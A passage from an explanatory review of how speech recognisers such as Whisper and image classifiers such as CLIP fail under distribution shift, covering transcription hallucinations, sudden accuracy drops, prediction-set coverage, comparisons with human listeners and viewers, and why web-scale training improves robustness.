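Koenecke, Choi and colleagues made the first large independent count of these hallucinations in *Careless Whisper* (2024). They used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran the segments through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023.

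Whisper's hallucinations often changed between runs, while its correct text stayed the same. The researchers therefore used a program to find segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4% of all those tested.

"Careless Whisper" classified 38% of the hallucinations as harmful because the text described violence, made up facts about people or imitated an authority. In one case, a speaker told a story about a boy and an umbrella, and Whisper added that someone had "killed a number of people". The rest of a transcript was often highly accurate, which makes such additions more believable.

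These hallucinations have little effect on an average. The segments contained about 14 words each, so if every hallucination added 20 words, the WER of the whole collection would rise by only about two percentage points. The count of 187 is probably too low, because the method misses any hallucination that is identical in both runs.

Hallucinations were more common for people who paused for a larger share of the time, as people with aphasia often do. WildASR used noise bursts to test this weakness.

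### Recordings without any speech

The extreme case of a pause is a recording with no speech. WER can't be calculated for it, because WER divides by the number of spoken words, which is zero. Researchers instead count how often a recogniser outputs any text.

Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings in Barański and colleagues' test, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Using different recordings, Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same model in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The rate evidently depends heavily on the sounds and settings, so neither figure predicts how often Whisper will invent text in a particular office.

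Newer recognisers have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports rates of 25.2% for Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3% for Funasr-ASR on its own noise recordings. These rates are lower than Whisper's in the other tests, but the recordings differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress.

### Does the hallucination rate rise with the shift?

Atwany and colleagues tested 20 recognisers on recordings of speech from many sources, using 1,000 examples from each. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each transcript with the reference and decided whether it contained a hallucination:

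hallucination error rate = recordings with a hallucination / all recordings

The table gives WER first and the hallucination error rate second.

| Recordings | Whisper large-v3 | wav2vec 2.0 | SeamlessM4T large |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2.2% / 0.3% | 6.5% / 0.0% | 3.4% / 0.5% |
| Medical conversations | 19.2% / 4.5% | 47.9% / 13.7% | 44.5% / 27.4% |
| US Supreme Court | 18.8% / 15.4% | 32.6% / 14.8% | 34.2% / 30.0% |
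| Meetings | 23.4% / 10.1% | 53.0% / 22.7% | 63.7% / 46.2% |
| Speech at home | 32.4% / 15.8% | 64.0% / 18.6% | 58.9% / 34.6% |

Whisper's word error rate (WER) was almost the same on the medical and court recordings, but its hallucination rate was more than three times as high on the court recordings. Someone who compared only WER would wrongly expect the two sets of transcripts to be equally trustworthy.

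Atwany and colleagues measured how far each collection differs from LibriSpeech by comparing a network's average internal values on the two. The increase in hallucinations correlated with this distance at 0.91, slightly more strongly than WER did. Each collection is a single data point, and the collections differ in noise, vocabulary and length, so the result supports a general link between unfamiliar speech and hallucination but cannot show which difference causes the hallucinations.

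A model's design may also affect how often it hallucinates. wav2vec 2.0 matches sounds to letters without generating each word from the previous ones, and Atwany and colleagues found that models of this kind hallucinate less relative to their WER. But that ratio can be low simply because the WER is high. In meetings and medical conversations, wav2vec 2.0 hallucinated more than twice as often as Whisper large-v3.

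All these rates depend on who or what judges the transcripts. On a set of badly wrong transcripts, two people agreed with each other 71% of the time, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a person 60% of the time. Differences of a few percentage points between recognisers therefore mean little, though the gap between 4.5% and 15.4% is harder to dismiss.

### Short and unfinished sentences

Tay and colleagues used the same measure on English clips of fewer than six words, such as "stop" or "how are you". The seven systems had WERs of 38.7% to 73.9% and hallucination rates of 20.5% to 38.5%. A short clip gives a recogniser little sound and almost no context. An error in so few words is also likely to change the meaning, so some of these hallucinations may be ordinary mishearings.

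Clips that the researchers cut off mid-sentence caused hallucinations less often in English, at rates between 6.1% and 12.4%. The danger with these clips is that the recogniser completes the sentence. If a caller's connection drops after "delete" and the recogniser adds "all", an assistant may act on the longer command.

A high error rate can come from a small share of recordings. On short Japanese clips, Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 154.1%, but the judge found hallucinations in only 9.4% of the clips. A few runaway transcripts probably account for much of the excess, although the judge may have classed some loops as ordinary errors.

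Some recognisers also take written instructions, and the wording can affect their accuracy. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same request to transcribe a recording. The standard deviation of the error rate across the ten versions was at most 0.6 points on English speech, but 46.1 points on recordings of Chinese children.

### Street names

An average over words can also hide errors in the one word that matters. For *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by the name of a San Francisco boulevard, such as Alemany or Cesar Chavez. The study used 29 names and counted any spelling that sounded right as correct. Fifteen models got 44% of the names wrong on average.

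Whisper Large did better, getting 27% of the names wrong. Its word error rate (WER) was only 14% because every sentence also included the easy words "I'm on". Changing "Font" to "Bont" gets only one word and one letter wrong, but it could send a taxi to the wrong place.

Zhou and colleagues gave some of the models more context. Instructions saying that an address would follow hardly helped. Even when the instructions listed all 29 names, average accuracy was only 76%, so unfamiliar vocabulary explains only part of the problem.

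Accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for everyone else. The locations Google Maps returned for Whisper Base's transcripts were off by an average of 1.26 miles for the English-only group and 2.4 miles for the others. Only 19 people were in the English-only group, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The 44% does not describe the best available system. Five of the 15 models are Whisper models of different sizes, starting with the smallest, and seven come from one company, Deepgram. The names are also unusually hard to recognise, because many are Spanish and the rest of the sentence doesn't help identify them.

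Common names cause much less trouble. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation with names of people, products and apps, such as "Maria" and "Notion". The largest gap between names and other words was 9.7 points, for Deepgram without its custom-vocabulary option, and no system had a clear gap on quiet English speech. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so even the 9.7-point gap added 0.2 points to WER. A company that depends on names therefore needs to score them separately, using names its own customers will say.

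### A small step in noise, a large drop in accuracy

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, looked for sudden drops by adding noise to images of handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve robustness. For each method, they took the three networks that did best at noise level 4 and tested them at higher levels. Random guessing would score about 10%.

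| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

The ordinary small network lost 30 points in a single step. A fall this steep means that many digits fail at nearly the same noise level, so here even the average drops abruptly. Selecting networks by their level-4 score somewhat inflates the results at that level, but CAD and Mixup had the same advantage and fell much less.

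The results at level 4 would also mislead someone choosing a method, because CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup there but more than ten points behind at level 6.

Li, Hong and colleagues traced one cause by mapping which parts of a digit influenced each network's answer. The ordinary network relied on small local details, while the CAD network relied more on overall shape. Local details identify a digit well until noise covers them, and then they fail for most digits at once.

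Large-scale training did not prevent such drops. The researchers took CLIP, the model trained on captioned web pictures, and trained only a new final layer on clean digits. It matched a network trained from scratch on clean digits, but fell more than 40 points behind at the mildest noise level. The researchers suggest that this kind of noise is rare in CLIP's training data. When the digits were rotated, a change more common in ordinary pictures, CLIP was only slightly worse at mild levels and much better at strong ones.

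Handwritten digits are an unusual task for CLIP, so the 40-point drop may not occur with photographs. SwordBench (2026) used more familiar pictures, and the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier dropped visibly only once the same kind of noise reached severity 3.

### Do systems signal their failures?

Sudden failures would do less harm if the system gave a warning. A hallucinated transcript looks like any other, but some hallucinations are detectable. Running a recording twice reveals invented text that changes between runs, but takes twice the computation. Barański and colleagues' list of common inventions can serve as a filter, though it would also delete a "thank you" that someone actually said. Aparin and colleagues found that values inside Whisper's audio-processing layers separate recordings that lead to hallucinations from those that do not, so these values could serve as a warning,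 but Whisper doesn't show them to the reader.

An image classifier attaches a confidence to its answer. This confidence is trustworthy if, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found that confidence became less trustworthy as the inputs shifted further from the training data, even after they had adjusted it to match accuracy on ordinary data. It stayed most trustworthy when they averaged the outputs of several separately trained networks.

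Prediction sets turn confidence into a list of possible labels. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, from August 2026, tests lists built to contain the correct label 90% of the time:

1. For each of 25,000 ImageNet pictures, add up the probabilities of the correct label and of every label ranked above it.
2. Find the threshold that about 90% of these totals do not exceed. Suppose that it is 0.96.
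3. For a new picture, list labels from the most probable down for as long as the running total stays within the threshold. If the model gives "fox" 0.60, "wolf" 0.25, "dog" 0.10 and "cat" 0.03, the totals are 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.98, so the list is fox, wolf and dog.

The 90% guarantee holds only for pictures from the same source as the 25,000. On the damaged pictures described earlier, CLIP's coverage stayed close to 90% even at severity 5, but SigLIP's fell to 70%. Damage tends to spread the probabilities over more labels, which lengthens the list and partly compensates for the damage. This compensation fails when the model remains confident in wrong labels.

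Average coverage can hide complete failures on individual classes. On ImageNet-Sketch, it was about 86% for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. But for 10% to 12% of classes, the lists contained the correct label for fewer than 70% of the sketches, and for the worst classes they never contained it. With 50 sketches per class, almost no class would fall below 70% by chance if the guarantee still held. A larger SigLIP model labelled 72.8% of the sketches correctly, but its coverage was still below 70% for 11% of classes.

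Results on ordinary photographs are a poor predictor of which classes will fail. For CLIP, a class's accuracy on ImageNet photographs had a correlation of 0.14 with its coverage on sketches. Accuracy on sketches had a correlation of 0.70 with that coverage, but measuring it requires labelled sketches.

The length of the list is a more practical warning. Among sketches whose lists had five labels or fewer, CLIP's coverage was 88% and the lists averaged 2.3 labels. Only 47% of the sketches met that limit, so a person would have to label the other 53%.

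## Do people cope better than machines?

People often no longer cope better than machines. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, the best image classifiers labelled distorted pictures more accurately than people on average, and in background noise the best speech recogniser made about a third as many errors as people. People still did far better on a collection of clips that includes very short replies and interrupted sentences, where recognisers often invent text.

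### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires giving people and machines the same inputs. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) measured human errors by adding a standard set of telephone calls to the recordings that a transcription company processed each week for Microsoft, without telling the transcribers it was a test. They received the same short segments as the recogniser, with only one side of the call. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it, so the human score represents a professional service rather than a single listener. Even this service made almost twice as many errors on the more informal calls as on the others.

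Human accuracy also depends on listening time. Huisman (2026), in *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, tested how replaying clips affected one listener. This person's word error rate (WER) on 40 clips of children was 20.4% when they heard each clip once, and 13.7% in a second round with up to three hearings. Some of the gain probably came from having just transcribed the same clips. A single hearing is the right test for comparing a recogniser with a person in conversation, but replays are suitable when the comparison is with a typist.

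People and networks must also choose from the same set of answers. Few people can name ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, so a test with all 1,000 labels would measure knowledge of breeds as well as eyesight. Experimenters therefore ask people to choose among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. A network trained on the 1,000 labels gives each label a probability, so experimenters average the probabilities within each category and take the category with the highest average. Adding the probabilities instead would favour categories that contain many labels, such as dog.

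Whether people outperform a recogniser can depend on who is tested. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser adapted to one Czech speaker with dysarthria, a condition that impairs control of the muscles used in speech. Eight listeners who did not know the speaker had an average character error rate of 118%. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them, at 42%, was significantly more accurate than the recogniser.

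### Distorted pictures

The 16-category task comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who used it in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) to compare people with image networks. At the time, people were far more accurate than the best models on distorted pictures. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues reported that the gap was narrowing.

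Better scores on blurred or noisy pictures could simply mean that newer models had trained on such pictures. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to rule this out, with six distortions that should be very rare even among billions of web pictures:

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short strokes, which removes its texture.
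- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and misaligns its colours.
- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other pictures.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. The mosaic and stickers distortions add misleading details, so a classifier has to rely on the picture as a whole. The geometric shapes distortion tests whether a classifier can recognise an object from the parts that remain visible, which people learn to do as infants.

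Li and colleagues recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The remaining 19 sat in a darkened cabin with their heads on a chin rest. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice pictures had different distortions from the test pictures, so participants could not get used to the test distortions beforehand. Each participant classified 600 test pictures, which gave 11,400 answers.

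The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA02 are large transformers and had the two highest overall scores in the published results. ResNet-50 represents older networks trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
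| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 19.9% |

EVA02 beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. The older ResNet-50 did far worse than people on all six. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), also did better overall than the average person.

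How far the models lead depends heavily on which distortions are tested. On the first three distortions in the table, the best person averaged 64.0%, slightly ahead of EVA02's 63.3% and well ahead of EVA-G's 57.7%. When the vertical lines were strongest, the best person beat every model. EVA-G's overall lead comes entirely from the other three distortions, where it averaged 77.2% and the best person averaged 46.5%.

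Two of those three distortions hide the object. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest. Li and colleagues suspect that models classify some of these pictures from the remaining background. If so, part of the models' advantage comes from associating objects with their usual surroundings, such as boats with water, and that part would disappear on photographs of objects in unusual places. The EVA models were also trained partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, so covered objects are less new to them than LAION-C's designers intended.

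The 55.2% for the "best person" averages the highest scores of different people. Each session had two sets of five blocks of pictures, with a single distortion in each set, so only about six people saw each distortion. More participants would probably have produced higher best scores. People also had an advantage over the models, because they could get used to a distortion over 300 pictures while the models learned nothing during the test.

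Distorted pictures can also contain more usable information than people pick up. After Li and colleagues trained one large model on other pictures with the same six distortions, its accuracy on those with the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Those pictures therefore held plenty of usable information that neither people nor models without this training had picked up.

### Speech in background noise

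People were once far better than computers at recognising speech. In *Benchmarking human performance for continuous speech recognition*, Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues (1996) called it well established that people outperformed computers "by orders of magnitude" on a wide range of tasks, and noted that people do much better when they know the subject.

In a listening experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues mixed 30 English recordings with noise at signal-to-noise ratios from −2.5 to 10 dB. The recordings averaged 11 seconds and contained several loosely connected sentences. Each of the 20 participants transcribed three clean recordings, three noisy ones and 15 that noise-removal programs had processed. Participants could pause and replay the audio.

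| Listener or recogniser | Word accuracy, clean | Word accuracy, noisy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 9.5 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 4.0 |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 25.9 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 36.4 |

On clean speech, people and all the recognisers scored within four points of one another. In noise, Parakeet was more than nine points ahead of people, and QuartzNet, a small older network, was 27 points behind them. Whisper Base matched people almost exactly, so de Oliveira and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they claim that Whisper and Parakeet beat people in every condition.

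The human score is based on 60 transcripts of noisy recordings, and the participants came "from diverse backgrounds". If some were not native speakers of English, native speakers would probably have lost less accuracy. People also got 4.9% of the words wrong in clean recordings, where lapses of attention and spelling mistakes are more likely causes than mishearing. Even if the noisy transcripts contained as many of these slips, people would still have made about twice as many errors because of noise as Parakeet made errors of any kind.

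Other comparisons support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Eleanor Chodroff and Chloe Patman tested recognisers, identified in Organisator's *Automatic speech recognition makes great progress* as wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3, against native British listeners in difficult conditions. University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that current systems sometimes surpassed people, but needed vastly more training data than a person hears while learning to understand speech. By contrast, Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* places modern recognisers between normal and "mildly impaired" compared with human listeners. The choice of recogniser could explain much of this disagreement, since Parakeet and QuartzNet differed by 37 points on the same noisy recordings.

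### Dutch children, older adults and Flemish speakers

People's supposed advantage has also been tested on unfamiliar voices. Huisman played 40 short utterances, once each, to 20 native Dutch listeners in a quiet room. The speakers were children aged 7 to 11 talking to a machine. The listeners had a word error rate (WER) of 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google's telephone recogniser and 18.5% for a Conformer network trained on Dutch speech.

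Neither difference from people was statistically significant, but 40 utterances are too few to show that people and machines are equally good. Averaged by utterance, Google's lead was 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points calculated from the published test. The true difference could therefore be anything from a nine-point lead for Google to a two-point lead for people. The listener in the replay trial improved by 6.7 points, more than Google's lead, so allowing three hearings might have removed that lead.

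Ten of the listeners were parents or carers of a Dutch-speaking child, but they did no better than the rest (18.0% against 17.2%). Familiarity with their own children's speech may not help them understand other children, and speech at these ages is already fairly close to adult speech.

Student studies from the same group at Delft University of Technology extended the test to other speakers. Weng's *Human vs AI* found that people and recognisers had comparable error rates on Dutch speakers over 65. Popa's *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech* found that recognisers made fewer errors than Dutch listeners on Flemish, the Dutch spoken in northern Belgium. Flemish listeners would probably have found this speech easier, so the second result is weak evidence about people in general.

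*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) brings together results on all three groups of speakers. The recognisers did about as well as the listeners overall and better in some cases, and Google's was the best recogniser. The researchers also ran the recognisers on the full collections the clips came from and found that the choice of clips influenced the conclusions. They call their results preliminary.

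### Why people did so well on WildASR

WildASR seems to contradict all this. Tay and colleagues gave independent annotators samples from it in random order, and the annotators' average error rate was 4.7%. The seven recognisers had word error rates of 18.2% to 29.4% on English-speaking children, and their averages were even higher on very short English clips and on English conversation interrupted by bursts of noise.

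Both findings can hold because the tests differ in several ways, the most important probably being what makes the recordings difficult. Background noise covers the words, so people lose information just as machines do, and a recogniser may have been trained on more noisy speech than the listeners have ever heard. Many WildASR clips are unusual in other ways but remain clearly audible. A person can write down a lone "yeah" or a sentence that stops halfway, while a recogniser may complete the sentence or write something unrelated.

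Selection also lowered the human error rate, because Tay and colleagues removed unintelligible recordings before the test. If people got 4% of the words wrong in 95 recordings and 60% wrong in five others of the same length, their average would be 6.8%, but discarding the five would lower it to 4%. A recogniser's average would fall less if it failed on different recordings. Removing unintelligible recordings is reasonable in a search for failures that better recognisers could avoid, but it understates people's error rate on everything a microphone picks up.

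The two studies also treat the worst transcripts differently. De Oliveira and colleagues counted any word accuracy below zero as zero, which caps the WER of each recording at 100%. WildASR has no such cap. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 5% on nine recordings and gets stuck in a loop on the tenth, where its WER is 400%. Its average WER is 14.5% with the cap and 44.5% without it. A person with a WER of 20% on every recording would therefore do worse than the recogniser with the cap but better without it.

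The 4.7% is an average over all kinds of clip, and people may well have done worse on children's speech. Annotators who transcribe recordings for a benchmark may also work more carefully than Huisman's volunteers, who heard each clip only once. The difference between the two studies, 4.7% against 17.6%, is therefore weak evidence that English-speaking children are easier to understand than Dutch ones.

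### Do people and machines fail on the same items?

They do so more often than chance would produce, but far from always. For pictures, Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here a person and a model agree on a picture if both label it correctly or both get it wrong. If each is right on half the pictures, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Exactly one of them is right on the remaining 30%, so a person could still correct many of the model's mistakes, and the model could correct many of the person's.

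The published values of κ are at most about 0.45, much the same as Geirhos and colleagues found for older models in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. But the low values are hard to interpret because each participant saw different pictures, so nobody can calculate from this experiment how often two people fail on the same picture, which is the natural standard for judging a model.

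In speech, the overlap looks larger. Across clean, noisy and processed recordings, de Oliveira and colleagues found that people's accuracy on individual recordings correlated with that of recognisers, at 0.73 for wav2vec 2.0, 0.81 for Parakeet and 0.87 for a smaller version of Whisper Large. Some of this correlation arises because both people and recognisers do worse on damaged audio than on clean audio. It also depends on the cap. Without it, the correlation for the English version of Whisper Base fell from 0.82 to 0.32, because the model produced a few runaway transcripts and people produced none.

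A recogniser's scores may closely match people's under one kind of shift but not under the opposite shift. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) compared 140 people in the United States with a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0, using English sentences played at eight speeds. As the speech became faster than normal, people's scores and the recogniser's fell together, with a correlation of 0.99. However, this correlation is based on averages at only a few speeds, and almost any two sets of scores that fall steadily would correlate about as closely. When the speech was slower than normal, people lost much less accuracy than the recogniser.

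People and machines can also reach similar scores in different ways. *Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* compares Whisper with 75 people on sentences read in US and Spanish accents. Some sentences ended in a predictable word, as in "The farmer milked the cows", and others ended in an unlikely one, such as "nose". The accents affected Whisper and people to a similar degree, but they used sentence context differently.

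People and recognisers also respond differently when they can't make out a word. Huisman's listeners left out many more words than either recogniser did, probably because people prefer to write nothing when they are unsure. In the Flemish test, Popa found that people's wrong guesses tended to fit the context, while recognisers more often wrote unrelated words.

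## Why do systems trained on web-scale data lose less?

Systems trained on web-scale data lose less largely because their training data already contain many of the inputs that older tests treat as new. CLIP does well on drawings largely because it trained on millions of them. When researchers trained it without drawings, its accuracy on them fell by almost half. It kept its advantage on unfamiliar photographs, however, so familiarity with drawings is only part of the explanation. There is less evidence on speech recognisers, but it suggests the same pattern.

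### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, after training it on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that came with them. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, v. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Training takes pairs of pictures and captions in batches, often of many thousands. For each picture, CLIP calculates how probable it is that each caption in the batch belongs to it:

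P(caption j | picture i) = e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) / (e^(sᵢ₁/τ) + … + e^(sᵢₙ/τ))

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j, n is the number of pairs in the batch, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. This method, called contrastive training, adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the true caption for each picture and of the true picture for each caption.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a tester writes a caption for every label and picks the caption most similar to the picture. Suppose that "a photo of a fox" has a similarity of 0.30, "a photo of a wolf" 0.25 and "a photo of a dog" 0.20. With τ = 0.05, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the answer is fox. The same method works for ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so CLIP can be tested on ImageNet zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's training pictures.

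In the post announcing CLIP, OpenAI compares a large version of the system with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on that dataset.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | CLIP's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
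| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The ImageNet-A result exaggerates the difference, because that set contains only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, and ResNet-101 is a similar model. CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R, but that set has only 200 classes, so the score doesn't show that CLIP classifies renditions more accurately than photographs. But even on ImageNetV2, where CLIP's lead is smallest, its accuracy fell by about half as many points as ResNet-101's.

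### Whisper and a recogniser with the same LibriSpeech score

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio and the transcripts that came with it. Of these, 117,000 hours are in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 pair speech in other languages with English translations. They wanted the audio to vary but not the quality of the transcripts, so they used programs to remove text that another recogniser had probably written, such as transcripts entirely in capitals.

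"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" compares Whisper large-v2 with the version of wav2vec 2.0 whose word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech's test-clean set was closest to Whisper's. The table shows both models' WER on some of the other test sets.

| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v2 | Fewer errors with Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
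| LibriSpeech test-other | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| FLEURS, read sentences | 14.6% | 4.4% | 69.9% |
| Common Voice, volunteers' recordings | 29.9% | 9.0% | 69.9% |
| Switchboard, telephone calls | 28.3% | 13.8% | 51.2% |
| CORAAL, interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% | 54.5% |
| CHiME-6, dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
| Average of all 13 other sets | 29.3% | 12.8% | 55.2% |

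Whisper's error rate still rises by about 10 points outside test-clean, compared with almost 27 for wav2vec 2.0. Whisper's lead is smallest on test-other, which consists of audiobooks like those wav2vec 2.0 trained on.

Network size is unlikely to explain the difference. The smallest Whisper model had a word error rate of 6.7% on test-clean, far worse than the best LibriSpeech-trained models, but did about as well as the best of them on the other datasets. However, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 differ in design as well as data, and wav2vec 2.0 ran without a language model in this comparison.

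### Equal scores, unequal preparation

Both comparisons match two models on a test that only one of them had trained for. Radford and colleagues point out that the same problem affects comparisons with people. A person who transcribes LibriSpeech has not practised on a thousand hours of similar audiobooks, so the human score measures performance on unfamiliar material, while the score of a model trained on LibriSpeech measures performance on familiar material. Models that matched one human listener on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as that person on other datasets, whereas the best Whisper models came close to the person's results on both.

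In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained a small CLIP model on about 200 million web pictures from LAION-400M, after removing near-duplicates, and another on the same pictures plus just over a million from ImageNet. Adding the ImageNet pictures raised accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7% on ImageNet and from 54.2% to 59.7% on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.2%, and on ObjectNet it fell slightly, from 44.8% to 44.0%.

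Training on ImageNet raises a model's ImageNet score by several points, but this gain doesn't carry over to tests that are less like ImageNet. An ImageNet-trained classifier can therefore look as good as CLIP even though it is less accurate on most other pictures. These few points cannot account for CLIP's leads of 35 or 40 points.

### Captions, prompts or pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its advantage: the number of training pictures, the kinds of picture, the captions, the wording of the labels at test time, and contrastive training. The paper compared models by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

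To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed a set of pictures with both captions and labels. ImageNet pictures already had labels, and many came from Flickr, so the researchers retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. This text contained the name of the class for 94% of the pictures. They trained one network on the captions by CLIP's method and another on the ordinary labels. Under most of the shifts, both networks fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy on the standard test to accuracy on the shifted one, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the trained text network from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

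In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the varied pictures but removed most of the language. They started with a network trained on 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names to label 1.7 million of the pictures, and trained the network further on those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. CLIP training on the same collection gave 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

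Some of the more than 100 variants of the label wording raised effective robustness, but only because they made the model less accurate. Suppose a model scores 80% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNetV2, where the line given earlier predicts 68.6%. If it guessed at random on a quarter of the pictures, it would score about 60% and 54%, and the line would predict 46.4%. Its effective robustness would rise from 3.4 to 7.6 points even though it did worse on both tests.

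Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness. The number of pictures was already an unlikely cause, since models trained on less data of the same kind stay on the line. That left the kinds of pictures in the training data as the main cause. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers train on varied web pictures without paying people to label them.

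The models in the two main experiments scored only about 30% to 50% on ImageNet, so the experiments could have missed a benefit of language that appears only in much better models. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, did conclude that training on captions matters. Among more than 200 models, only three were accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. All three had trained on captions, but also on at least 400 million web pictures, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures. Fang and colleagues' experiments can, so they are better evidence on this point.

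Two CLIP models of the same design show how much the choice of pictures matters. Schuhmann (2022) reports that CLIP models trained on the public LAION-400M collection match or come close to OpenAI's, whose training data are private. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list the scores of the small versions:

| Training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
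| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 63.4% | 44.1% | 42.3% | 69.2% | 31.4% |
| LAION-400M | 62.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 73.5% | 21.6% |

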